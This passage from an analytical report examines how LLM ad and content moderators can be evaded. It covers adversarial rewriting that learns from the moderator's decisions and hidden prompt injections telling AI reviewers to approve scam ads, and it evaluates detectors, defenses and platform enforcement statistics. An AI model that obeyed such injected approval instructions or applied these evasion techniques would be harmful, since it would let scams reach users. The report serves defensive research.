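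| C | Blocks it | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | No |

The moderator passed two of the three posts, but only one counts, so ASR@Readable is 33%. The score is $(1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 \approx 0.42$. Unlike BODEGA, this measure doesn't penalize a rewrite for looking different from the original.

### Most posts got through

The researchers also submitted the 5,002 texts without rewriting them, using the same moderation prompts. The first column of numbers gives the share each model missed in this one-shot test, and the other columns give ASR@Readable after 12 rounds.

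| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | All categories | Advertising and traffic diversion | Gambling and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 82.0% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 79.2% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 81.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 92.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 81.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 95.1% |
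| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 89.8% |

A set of small open models did even worse, averaging 91.2%. Abusive posts were the hardest to get past the leading models, at 62.5%.

The average of 80.3% includes posts that the moderators would have missed anyway. Even if every one of those also counted as a success after rewriting, the attack must have succeeded on about 68% of the posts that the moderators had caught at first:

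$$\frac{80.3 - 38.4}{100 - 38.4} \approx 68\%$$

The one-shot test had no rewriting, so the increase combines the effect of rewriting once with the effect of learning from the moderator's decisions. The researchers report that success rose quickly in the early rounds and then leveled off, so learning did help.

The two most relevant categories differ somewhat from deceptive advertising. The moderator's prompt defines a violation of "advertising and traffic diversion" as giving explicit contact details, even if the seller is honest. "Gambling and fraud" includes impersonated officials and false promises of high returns, but also ordinary promotion of betting. The prompts also include an instruction to pass a post when the evidence is insufficient. Disguises make evidence harder to find, so a stricter prompt might have stopped more of the rewrites.

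A stricter prompt would also block more honest posts, and EvoHarmBench doesn't measure this. Attackers can cause false alarms on purpose, as Shi and colleagues did with altered pictures. A fuller test would therefore include honest posts, some with the slang and wordplay found in disguised posts.

Fine-tuning on platform data barely helped. The researchers trained three of the small models on 5,000 real posts that experts had labeled, half of them harmful. ASR@Readable fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers didn't train any model on the rewrites that had fooled it. That might work better, as it did for King and colleagues' scam-page detector, at least until the attacker found new ways to disguise posts.

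### Whether people would understand the rewrites

A rewrite counts as a success only if the comparison model rates its meaning as preserved. To check these ratings, people read 438 rewrites that moderators had passed. The model had rated 272 of them as recognizable, and the people agreed on 228 (83.8%). They also found harmful meaning in 128 of the 166 that the model had rated too low to count as successes.

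Because the comparison model missed so many harmful rewrites, the researchers call ASR@Readable a conservative lower bound. This doesn't follow. They had deliberately sampled equal numbers of high and low ratings, whereas high ratings are far more common in the full results. If the same error rates apply to the seven leading models, people would confirm about 67% of all the rewrites as successes:

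$$0.803 \times 0.838 \approx 0.67$$

Harmful rewrites that the comparison model wrongly discounted would raise this figure, but only by about 15 percentage points, to roughly 83%, even if moderators passed every post in the remaining 19.7%. The human-checked rate could therefore be well below 80.3% or slightly above it, but most of the rewrites succeed either way.

Customers may be harder to reach than this suggests. The comparison model reads the original beside the rewrite, while a customer sees only the rewrite. A rewrite needs only a rating of 3 to succeed, which for posts with contact details means that a reader can work out the details with considerable reasoning. Someone who already wants to gamble might make that effort, but a person scrolling past an ad for an unfamiliar diet pill probably wouldn't, so an attack that rewrites scam ads would need a stricter threshold.

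### A weaker attacker

The results also depend heavily on the model that does the rewriting. When the researchers kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator but replaced DeepSeek with Qwen3-32B in all its roles, overall success fell from 73.0% to 39.9%. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts without any rewriting, so 12 rounds of rewriting by Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing. Some of the drop may come from the ratings, because Qwen3-32B also replaced DeepSeek as the comparison model.

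As the attacker, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 12.3% of cases. In 79.5% of cases, it refused, returned a warning or wrote a version that broke no rule. When it did attempt a disguise, it succeeded about 60% of the time. The low overall success rate therefore reflects GPT-5.5's safety training more than the moderator's robustness, and a scammer can use a different model.

The researchers describe their instructions as reusable, and success exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters. But they tested each instruction on the same texts the program had used to improve it. Testing it on new posts from the same cluster would show whether a scammer could refine one instruction and reuse it on hundreds of ads.

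### Limiting the number of attempts

EvoHarmBench's attacker sees each of the moderator's decisions and the reason for it, and never loses its account. It needs about 13 decisions for each text, one for the first instruction and one for each of the 12 revisions. A cluster averages 22 texts, so attacking it takes roughly 280 submissions.

Older attacks need many more queries. BODEGA counts queries but doesn't limit them, and it gives the attacker a numerical score that shows whether an edit brings the attack closer to success. In the 2024 contest, TextTrojaners used more than 15,000 queries per rumor against the adversarially trained classifier. At one ad review per day, that would take over 40 years. Przybyła and colleagues call limited access to the classifier the first barrier against such attacks.

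How much does a limit help against an attacker who needs only a few attempts? If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of passing, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, an advertiser who gets 3 attempts succeeds 27% of the time, and one who gets 13 succeeds 75% of the time. But a scammer with 3 attempts on each of ten accounts has a 96% chance of success. Limits on attempts therefore work only if the platform can link the accounts through signals such as shared payment details. Real attempts also aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from rejections does better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps submitting nearly the same ad does worse.

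A platform could also withhold the moderator's reasons, which the attacker in EvoHarmBench uses to plan its next revision. The researchers don't report how well the attacker would do with only a "pass" or "block". But honest advertisers need the reasons to fix their ads, and Przybyła and colleagues point out that regulation, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, may push platforms to disclose more about their moderation.

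An attacker can still practice on a different model. EvoHarmBench took 1,000 final rewrites made against each of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and submitted them to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% got past the new model, although the attacker had never received its decisions. Without rewriting, the three models missed only 32% to 37% of the posts. Disguised text seems to transfer far better than the altered pictures in Shi and colleagues' study, which rarely fooled a second guard model.

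Attackers can also train in advance with reinforcement learning. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) reports that this can greatly reduce the number of queries they need during the attack, but may not work if the platform updates its classifier often. Strict query limits and frequent updates therefore reinforce each other, because the limits slow the attacker's learning and the updates make it outdated.

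### Adding pictures

For ads, the rewriting model would need to be able to change the picture, the speech and the landing page as well as the caption. Checking that each new version keeps the ad's meaning would be harder. In the hypothetical breakfast drink ad, a caption and a picture of pencil marks together imply that the drink makes children taller. If an earlier version had stated the height claim in the caption, a judge that compared only the captions would mark the meaning as lost, so the judge would have to assess the whole ad. Ideally, people who had never seen the original would look at each version and write down what they think the seller is promising.

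A multimodal test should also report success after one, three and ten submissions, since these numbers matter more to a platform than success after unlimited attempts.

*AdamMeme* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest existing test, and it uses memes. One model rewrites a meme's text while the picture stays the same. It uses the target model's results on similar memes to write a version meant to be harder for the target, while keeping the false belief that makes the meme harmful. If the target's score drops, the process moves on to a related meme and continues from there.

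AdamMeme is adaptive and multimodal, but it doesn't measure evasion. A language model grades the target's explanation of the harm from 1 to 10, so a low grade may mean that the explanation was shallow, not that the target would have approved the harmful meme. Average grades ranged from 4.13 for Qwen-VL-Chat to 7.44 for Step-1o-Vision, with GPT-4o at 7.38. The attacker also can't change the image, although an advertiser can.

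*Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the defense. It describes a family of safety models from Alibaba, built by a team that includes some of the EvoHarmBench researchers. Their training data includes pictures with tiny or faint text, altered logos, partly hidden objects and prohibited products presented as ordinary ones. One stage of training finds categories that the model confuses and shows it similar-looking pictures from them side by side, so that it has to learn which detail makes one a violation. The team also collects the model's failures, including those from live use, and generates similar pictures for further training.

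The best version of Yuvion VL scored 58.9 on EVADE, the benchmark of disguised product claims. Kimi K2.5, the best of the much larger general models tested, scored 53.4, and GPT-5.4 scored 50.8. These scores may not be comparable with those in the original EVADE study, because Qiu and colleagues simplified the scoring of some benchmarks. Of the eight public safety benchmarks, this version of Yuvion VL did worst on EVADE, even though its developers had made disguised content their main concern.

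Xuanwu, the small moderation model from Hello Group, had similar results. Zhang and colleagues included 257,000 examples of disguised spam in one stage of its training. The model's recall on deliberately hard-to-read text was 82.8%, compared with 76.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training for the task. Both teams measured these gains on fixed collections of disguised content.

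## Hidden instructions to AI ad reviewers: the reviewerpress.com page

Instead of rewriting an ad, a scammer can give instructions to the AI that reviews it. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding a scam page with hidden instructions for an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The page, on reviewerpress.com, advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. Clicking the discount revealed a "Buy Now" button that led to a shop on another site.

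Unit 42's fuller report, *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), counts 24 attempts at prompt injection on that one page. Prompt injection is the placing of text in the material under review that a language model may obey as an instruction. All 24 attempts contained much the same order to approve the ad, and some added a false assurance that someone had already checked it. The seller hid them from customers by making text invisible, burying it in the page's code, encoding it or adding it only after the page had loaded. Notes in the code label the techniques by number and name, which suggests that whoever built the page was working through a list of known tricks.

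### No confirmed approval

Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. Anyone can put a page online without a platform's approval, so the page shows only that somebody tried. Some coverage, such as SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild*, nevertheless reports that the page manipulated an AI reviewer into approving the ad. Unit 42 invited this mistake by calling the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in the heading above its statement. It also doesn't name the platform whose reviewer the seller targeted.

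Injections of any kind are still rare on the web. Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for typical phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in a million. A phrase search misses unusual wording, so the true number is probably higher. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Some scammers target AI systems other than ad reviewers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page with hidden instructions for AI coding agents to pay for a bogus license key.

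### Task and ad in one stream of text

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why such attacks are possible. A database can keep commands separate from data, so developers can stop an attacker from slipping a command into a website form. A language model has no such separation. It predicts what comes next from a single sequence containing the platform's task, the policy and the ad, so a sentence from the advertiser can influence it in the same way as one from the platform.

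The wording of a video's description can't give a new task to the BERT model that Kulsum and colleagues trained on YouTube scams, because that model's task is built into its weights. A language model receives its task as part of the input, next to text that the advertiser wrote. Hidden words can still lower the BERT classifier's score, much as extra sentences misled the classifiers of disaster posts, but the advertiser has to find out which words do this. With a language model, the advertiser can write an instruction asking for a favorable rating. Having the language model return a probability instead of a written answer doesn't solve the problem, because the ad still influences that probability.

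Hidden instructions also cost the seller nothing in sales, because customers never see them.

### Phishing pages that claimed to be harmless

The closest measurements come from phishing pages, which imitate a known company's site to steal passwords. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, built imitation login pages for ten brands and inserted 25 messages in eight places, such as the page's metadata, code comments, faint visible text and images, to make 2,000 pages. They also inserted messages into copies of 25 real phishing pages. They gave four models each page's code, screenshot and web address, and asked whether it was phishing. Every model had recognized all the imitation and real pages without the messages, so the errors on pages with them show a lack of robustness rather than an inability to recognize phishing.

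The researchers compared a short prompt with a more detailed one and with their own defense, InjectDefuser, which puts the page's content between markers with unpredictable identifiers and tells the model never to follow instructions inside them. InjectDefuser also looks up the brand's genuine web addresses and checks that the model's answer has the right format.

| Test | Setup | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
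|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, imitation pages | Short prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Attack success, imitation pages | Detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Attack success, imitation pages | InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Attack success, real pages | Short prompt | 52.0% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 67.1% |
| Attack success, real pages | InjectDefuser | 8.9% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
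| Honest sites flagged | Short prompt | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Honest sites flagged | InjectDefuser | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 25.2% |

InjectDefuser helped every model, but only GPT-5 came close to resisting the attacks on the imitation pages. Gemma improved but also raised many more false alarms. All four models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The defense might work less well on ads than on phishing, because a list of genuine web addresses is little help with a product from an unknown brand.

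Koide and colleagues count any answer other than "phishing", including refusals and answers in the wrong format, as a success for the attacker. An ad platform that sent such responses to a human reviewer wouldn't approve those ads, so the rates probably overstate how many scams would run. On the other hand, the researchers used fixed messages, and a determined scammer would revise them after a failure.

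The most effective messages described the page as something harmless, such as material for security training, instead of giving the model orders. With the short prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. The reviewerpress.com page similarly gives a false assurance, which a model can treat as evidence even if it refuses every command in the ad.

Instructions in images can work too. In a separate test, the researchers put faint text into 40 pages and gave the models only screenshots. The models only had to say whether each page asked for login details, but the attack still succeeded on 1 to 10 of the 40 pages, depending on the model. Text hidden in the code was generally more effective than text in the visible page or its images. Models with better vision were better at reading faint instructions, so improving a reviewer's ability to read small print could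 make the reviewer easier to attack.

Most injections on the web are much less effective than this. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing 100 real injections. The models followed 3.9% of them when given the page as plain text and 1.1% when given its HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Many of these injections were crude and weren't written for summarization, whereas Koide and colleagues wrote theirs for phishing detectors. Khodayari and colleagues counted failed answers separately. With HTML, these made up 20.3% of the total, mostly because the pages were too long for some models.

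### Showing the model what customers see

A platform can give the model a screenshot instead of the page's code. This removes text that customers can't see, but not faint text in a picture or small print at the bottom of the page. Visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8% of injections. The timing of the screenshot matters because a page can add text after it loads. Screenshots also fail if the seller shows reviewers a different page from the one customers see.

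Another option is to keep the code and compare it with the screenshot. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool that does this for web pages and PDFs. It first looks for passages that resemble a list of typical instructions. For each one, it crops the part of the rendered page where the passage should appear and runs character recognition on it. If $S$ is the set of suspicious passages, $T$ the text in the file and $O$ the text that character recognition finds, the tool reports

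$$S \cap (T \setminus O)$$

which is the suspicious text that a reader can't see. It doesn't need to know how the author hid the text. Requiring both conditions also reduces false alarms, because honest pages contain plenty of hidden text, such as closed menus and descriptions for screen readers.

PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 research papers. The test favored the tool, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching for phrases like those on the tool's own list. Only 24 of the 113 were web pages. The tool also can't detect an instruction that exists only inside an image, since the file then has no text to compare. Speed is a smaller problem, because a large platform could spread the work over many machines. At this test's average of 44 seconds per document, one laptop would take about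 500 days to check a million landing pages.

Many systems check only a document's extracted text, so they lose evidence that the author hid some of it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested the effect of this loss on generated PDFs in *CrackedPDFs*. PromptGuard, a public injection detector, had low recall when given only the extracted text, while a detector that also used the text's placement and appearance reached an F1 of 96.0%. They caution that this result doesn't establish robustness on real documents.

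### Limiting what the model can decide

Marking the ad as data, as InjectDefuser does, and training models to put the developer's instructions first both make an attack less likely to succeed. David C warns that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself doesn't have, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Blocking known phrases is even less effective, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

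David C therefore advises developers to limit the damage that a fooled model can do. Allowing the model to answer only "approve", "reject" or "unsure" helps against some attacks, because it then can't send emails or corrupt the platform's records, and ordinary software can pass any other answer to a human. But this restriction doesn't prevent a wrong "approve", which is what a scammer wants.

David C recommends a rule that is more useful here: when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An advertiser has no authority to approve its own ad, so a model that has read the ad could reject it or send it to a human, but couldn't approve it alone. Large platforms have too many ads for humans to approve each one, so they could instead require a second approval from a score-only classifier, or from a check of the account's history and payment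 details, which the ad's text can't change.

### MPIDetector

A platform can also use a language model to look for injections before the ad reaches the reviewer. *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) tested this on text and images without training a new model. Li and Li told three general-purpose models to act as security researchers and gave them four worked examples, two harmless and two malicious. Each model labeled inputs as benign, suspicious or malicious and explained why. Li and Li counted "suspicious" as a detection.

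WebInject is an attack that hides a signal for AI web agents in the pixels of a page. A prompt written specifically for this attack has the model first look for unnatural noise, then read the content, and finally judge whether the two fit together.

| Model | Injected texts caught (of 210) | Harmless texts flagged (of 120) | Injected images caught (of 2,000) | WebInject screenshots caught (of 500) |
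|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 210 (100%) | 30 (25%) | 1,978 (98.9%) | 499 (99.8%) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 180 (85.7%) | 30 (25%) | 1,726 (86.3%) | 335 (67.0%) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 150 (71.4%) | 0 (0%) | 1,938 (96.9%) | 417 (83.4%) |

None of the models flagged any of the 1,072 harmless images, but 1,000 of those were photographs of yoga poses, which look nothing like a web page or an ad. A detector that flagged every screenshot and passed every photograph of a person would have scored almost perfectly on the WebInject test. The false alarm rate could be much higher on real ads, which often combine pictures with bold text and commands to buy.

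The image attacks may also have been easy to spot. A simple program that read the text in each image and searched for blacklisted phrases caught 88.3% of them with no false alarms, slightly better than Qwen. The special prompt made a large difference on WebInject, where Gemini caught only 66.2% without it and the other two about 11%. However, the prompt describes the kind of noise to look for, including greenish tints, so it may not work on an attack that looks different. Li and Li also report that *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for screenshots, flagged every harmless image, but they reproduced only its visual check, not the part that reads text.

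The false alarms on text are a serious problem for ad review. Suppose 1,000 of a million ads contain hidden instructions, a rate more than 100 times what Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. With Gemini's error rates, the detector would catch all 1,000 but also flag about 250,000 harmless ads, so only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Doubao flagged none of the harmless texts, but there were only 120 of them, so its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%. PhantomLint's comparison would allow the detector to run only on text that customers can't see, which should remove many false alarms.

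MPIDetector is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, so a scammer could write instructions for the detector as well as for the reviewer. Li and Li report no test of this.

### Hidden instructions as evidence of fraud

An honest seller has little reason to hide an instruction to approve an ad, so a platform can treat the instruction as evidence of fraud. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for grant applications, making attempted injections a scored part of the evaluation.

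This makes repetition risky for the seller. More copies raise the chance that at least one reaches the reviewing model, but they also raise the chance that a detector finds one. If a detector had only a 20% chance of noticing each of the 24 attempts on the reviewerpress.com page, and the chances were independent, it would notice at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{24} \approx 99.5\%$$

In practice, a detector that misses one copy is likely to miss similar ones, so the true probability would be lower.

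The platform would still have to check what an instruction asks for and who wrote it. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts by site owners to protect their content from AI companies or to identify automated visitors, so an honest shop might have such text on its landing page. The researchers also found 220 injections in comments and other contributions from users. A competitor could therefore get a shop's ads rejected by posting a customer review that tells the AI reviewer to approve them.

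The platform also cannot rely on the reviewing model to reject an injection it detects. In six of Khodayari and colleagues' tests, a model reported the injection but still followed it. A separate detector would be safer, with ordinary software holding back any ad the detector flags, whatever the reviewing model's verdict.

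## What gets past review at Google and Meta

Nobody has confirmed that the hidden instructions on reviewerpress.com ever got an ad approved. But Google's public archive of ads that have run contains thousands of other dubious ads, so those did get past its review. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University spent a year building AdLens, a tool that searches this archive for deceptive software ads. It flagged 3,842 ads, which together were shown more than 100 million times in Europe.

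### Searching an archive of approved ads

Google built the archive, its Ads Transparency Center, to satisfy rules such as the EU's Digital Services Act. *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026) describes how AdLens works. The researchers collected 188,834 creatives for programs, mobile apps and computer equipment, and removed those with duplicate text, which left 112,761. An embedding model ranked these by their similarity to known scam templates. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, then separately classified the suspicious ones, and Gemma 4 made the final classification where their results differed. All of these models except Qwen come from Google.

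| Category | Ads found | Impressions in Europe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scareware (invented threats) | 238 | over 16 million | A warning that the phone has 33 types of virus |
| False claims | 3,346 | about 89.9 million | An offer to recover photos deleted years ago |
| Hidden source or purpose | 258 | not given | A button that reads "Continue" and little else |

Using a third model to break ties amounts to a majority vote of three. If each model is wrong about a share $e$ of the ads, and their errors are independent, the panel is wrong about

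$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

With $e = 10\%$, that is 2.8%. The first two models disagree on only about 18% of the ads, so the third is needed only for those. But assuming independence is optimistic, since two of the three models belong to the same family and the same misleading wording could fool all three.

AdLens probably misses many deceptive ads. If a new kind of scam doesn't resemble any of the templates, the panel never receives it. The tool also does worse on ads without text, can't read Cyrillic or Arabic script in pictures, and doesn't yet handle video. On the other hand, if it wrongly flagged even 1% of the 112,761 ads, about 1,100 of its 3,842 finds would be mistakes. The scareware count is the easiest to trust, because an ad can't scan a phone and any virus count it shows is therefore false. Other claims, such as a promise to locate any phone from its number, are harder to judge without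 some knowledge of what software can do.

A few ads account for much of the exposure. According to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*, one ad in the false-claims category ran for more than two years and had 14.5 million impressions, about 16% of the category's total. Spider's Web's *Przepuścił 100 mln fałszywych reklam. Tak Google pomagał oszustom straszyć internautów* (2026) describes a Polish ad with about 1.1 million impressions that claimed to have found 178 viruses on the viewer's phone. It also notes that 100 million impressions implies fewer than 100 million victims, since most people who see an ad never click it.

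These ads are weak evidence about robustness. An advertiser who warned of 33 types of virus was probably not trying to hide the scam from a classifier, so Google's systems either failed to recognize an undisguised deception or applied a policy that allowed it. The ads with a hidden source are different, because no classifier can judge a creative that contains only a "Continue" button. One such ad in French had 1.6 million impressions. To catch it, a reviewer would have to look at the advertiser or the landing page.

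### One ad removed, 41 left running

The researchers also reported some of the ads through Google's "Report this ad" button. They used an EU-based account because Google sends users there updates on their reports, but not users in the US. Antipov writes that they reported more than 20 ads from ten thematic groups. Google judged most of them compliant, and some that it accepted as violations were still visible a week later. Google replied that it couldn't review one scareware ad, although the ad was publicly visible in the archive and still collecting impressions.

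The researchers also reported an ad whose landing page was on a domain connected to TamperedChef, a campaign that spreads data-stealing software through fake PDF programs. Several security services had already flagged the domain as malicious, and AdLens had found 42 ads that led to it. Google removed the reported ad and left the other 41 running.

This case is more damaging to Google than the rejected reports, which come from a small sample the researchers chose and may reflect a different reading of Google's policies. A malicious landing page justifies removing every ad that leads to it, whatever the ads look like. If Google removed the reported ad because of its landing page, it had the same reason to remove the other 41. If the ad's wording was the reason, Google apparently never checked the page.

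*Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (atomic14, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a YouTube ad that imitated an iPhone's "Storage Full" alert. The blogger reported it twice, and both times Google found nothing wrong. Google's own Gemini model flagged the ad in seconds. The blogger asks why Google doesn't use AI to catch such ads, though Google says it does. A model that recognizes one suspicious ad when asked about it could still wrongly flag far too many honest ads.

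Computing costs are unlikely to be the obstacle. The AdLens team rented a graphics processor for $1.57 an hour and finished the language-model work in under 12 hours, for less than $19. At that cost per ad, a billion text and image ads would take about $170,000. Newsday puts Google's ad revenue for 2025 at more than $200 billion. False alarms are the harder problem, because someone has to review them or explain them to advertisers.

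### Over 99% of the violations Google knows about

Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* gives a much more favorable account. In 2025, the company blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads, up from 5.1 billion the year before, and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. Of these, 602 million ads and 4 million accounts were linked to scams. Google also says its systems caught over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran.

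This doesn't contradict the AdLens findings, because a platform can't count violations that it never finds. Let $B$ be the violating ads that it blocks before they run, $A$ those that it finds and removes later, and $U$ those that it never finds. Google doesn't define its denominator, but if it counts only known violations, the share that it publishes and the share that one would like to know are

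$$\text{published share} = \frac{B}{B + A}, \qquad \text{true share} = \frac{B}{B + A + U}$$

If $A + B$ is 8.3 billion and exactly 99% of these ads never ran, the published share stays at 99% whatever the value of $U$.

| Violating ads never found | Published share | True share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 88% |
| 8.3 billion | 99% | 49.5% |

The published share can even move in the wrong direction. If Google found more of the scams that were already running, $A$ would grow and the share would fall, whereas rejecting every user report would shrink $A$ and raise the share. Most of the ads the AdLens team reported would not enter the calculation, because Google judged them compliant.

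The rise from 5.1 to 8.3 billion is just as hard to interpret, because Google may have caught a larger share of bad ads or advertisers may have submitted more of them. Google also reports an 80% cut in incorrect suspensions of advertisers but doesn't give the number before or after. It acted on more than four times as many user reports as in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many reports it received or how often its actions were correct.

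AdLens can't supply the missing figure either, because it covers software ads that ran in at least one European Economic Area country, while Google's totals cover all ads worldwide. Calculating the share of deceptive software ads that Google stops would require the number it blocked in the same category, region and period.

Google could estimate $U$ by having experts examine a random sample of live ads. If they found 50 deceptive ads among 10,000, the estimate would be that about 0.5% of live ads are deceptive, give or take roughly 0.14 percentage points of sampling error. The experts would miss some deceptions too, but the result wouldn't depend on what the classifier had already caught. A second sample, drawn in proportion to impressions, would measure how often people see deceptive ads. MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026) reports a complaint from VAB,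 a television advertising trade group, that Google hasn't disclosed how long scam ads ran or how many people saw them. The complaint is fair, though VAB's members compete with Google for advertisers.

Outsiders can also measure enforcement by collecting a sample of ads themselves. In late 2025, Google announced that it would label ads for unofficial visa services to show that they don't lead to government websites. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Google promised to label ads for unofficial visa providers*, reports an audit that searched for ads from overcharging visa providers. Only 8% of the ads it found carried the label. This figure includes the ads that Google missed, but it doesn't refute the 99%, because labeling is a different task from blocking scams.

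### Meta's 95% threshold

Leaked internal documents, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, gave outsiders some of this missing information about Meta. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher rates as a penalty, to deter them. According to an estimate in one document, Meta's users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

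A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach. The spokesperson said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. Both figures are compatible with a 95% threshold and give little information about the ads Meta missed. The 134 million removed ads can't be compared with the 15 billion figure, which is a count of views.

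What does a 95% threshold imply about Meta's priorities? Assume first that the scores are calibrated, meaning that of all advertisers with a score of 95%, 95% really are fraudulent. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of banning an honest advertiser and $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a fraudulent one continue. For an advertiser with score $p$, banning has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and not banning has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Banning is the better choice if

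$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when

$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19$$

Someone who chose this threshold to minimize expected harm would be treating one wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as one missed scammer. If 1,000 advertisers score 90%, about 900 of them are fraudulent, and the rule lets all 900 keep advertising to spare the 100 honest ones.

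Penalty rates lower this ratio. If higher prices prevent a share $d$ of the harm that a scammer would otherwise do, the expected loss from not banning falls to $(1-d)\,p\,C_{FN}$, and the implied ratio becomes $19(1-d)$. With $d = 0.5$, a wrongful ban counts 9.5 times as much as an unpunished scammer. This calculation leaves out the cost of the penalty to honest advertisers. It also leaves out Meta's revenue from the ads, which gives the company a reason to prefer a price increase to a ban even when a ban would be better for users.

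A high threshold is easier to defend for banning a whole business than for holding back a single ad. A wrongful ban can cut off a shop's customers, while an honest seller whose new ad waits an hour for a human reviewer loses little. If a wrongful delay is only a quarter as costly as a missed scam, the same calculation gives a threshold of 20%:

$$t = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1 + 4} = 20\%$$

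A platform could therefore delay an ad at a score of 20%, ask for more evidence of the advertiser's identity at a higher score, and keep the 95% threshold for bans.

### How far a score has to fall

The threshold also determines how far an attacker has to move the classifier's score. This is easiest to measure in log-odds, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same kind of score that the linear classifier in the ad-blocker example added up from its pixels. A probability of 95% gives a score of 2.94, and 50% gives 0.

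| Probability of fraud before the attack | Log-odds | Reduction needed, 95% threshold | Reduction needed, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3.18 | 0.23 | 3.18 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.65 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.96 | 6.91 |

With a 95% threshold, a scammer scored at 96% needs less than a tenth of the reduction that a 50% threshold would require. In the linear example, an attacker could take an ad from 99% to just under 95% by changing each pixel by about 1.4 steps out of 255, compared with 3.9 steps to get it under 50%. In practice, a vaguer promise or a less suspicious picture might be enough, and the ad could remain almost as deceptive.

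The threshold is hard to meet even without an attack, because most advertisers are honest. If 1% are fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99 before any evidence. Reaching odds of 19 to 1 requires evidence that is 1,881 times as likely to come from a fraudulent advertiser as from an honest one.

Attacks also undermine calibration. In the example of 1,000 advertisers who score 90%, 900 are fraudulent. If another 1,500 scammers who used to score 97% disguise their ads well enough to score 90%, the group contains 2,400 scammers among 2,500 advertisers, or 96%. Meta should ban the whole group by its own standard, but each advertiser still scores 90%. Engineers can correct this by checking a fresh sample of ads at each score and recalibrating the model, but they would have to keep doing so as scammers adapt.

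An advertiser who can't see the score has to experiment, and faster review speeds up the experiments. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most Responsive Search Ads, which it assembles from the advertiser's text, at submission. The attacker in EvoHarmBench needed about 13 decisions per text. That would take almost two weeks at one review a day but could take minutes with instant review, unless the platform suspended the account first. A platform could slow these experiments and still protect users by delaying its answer to new or suspicious accounts and not running their ads in the meantime.

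### A different page for the reviewer

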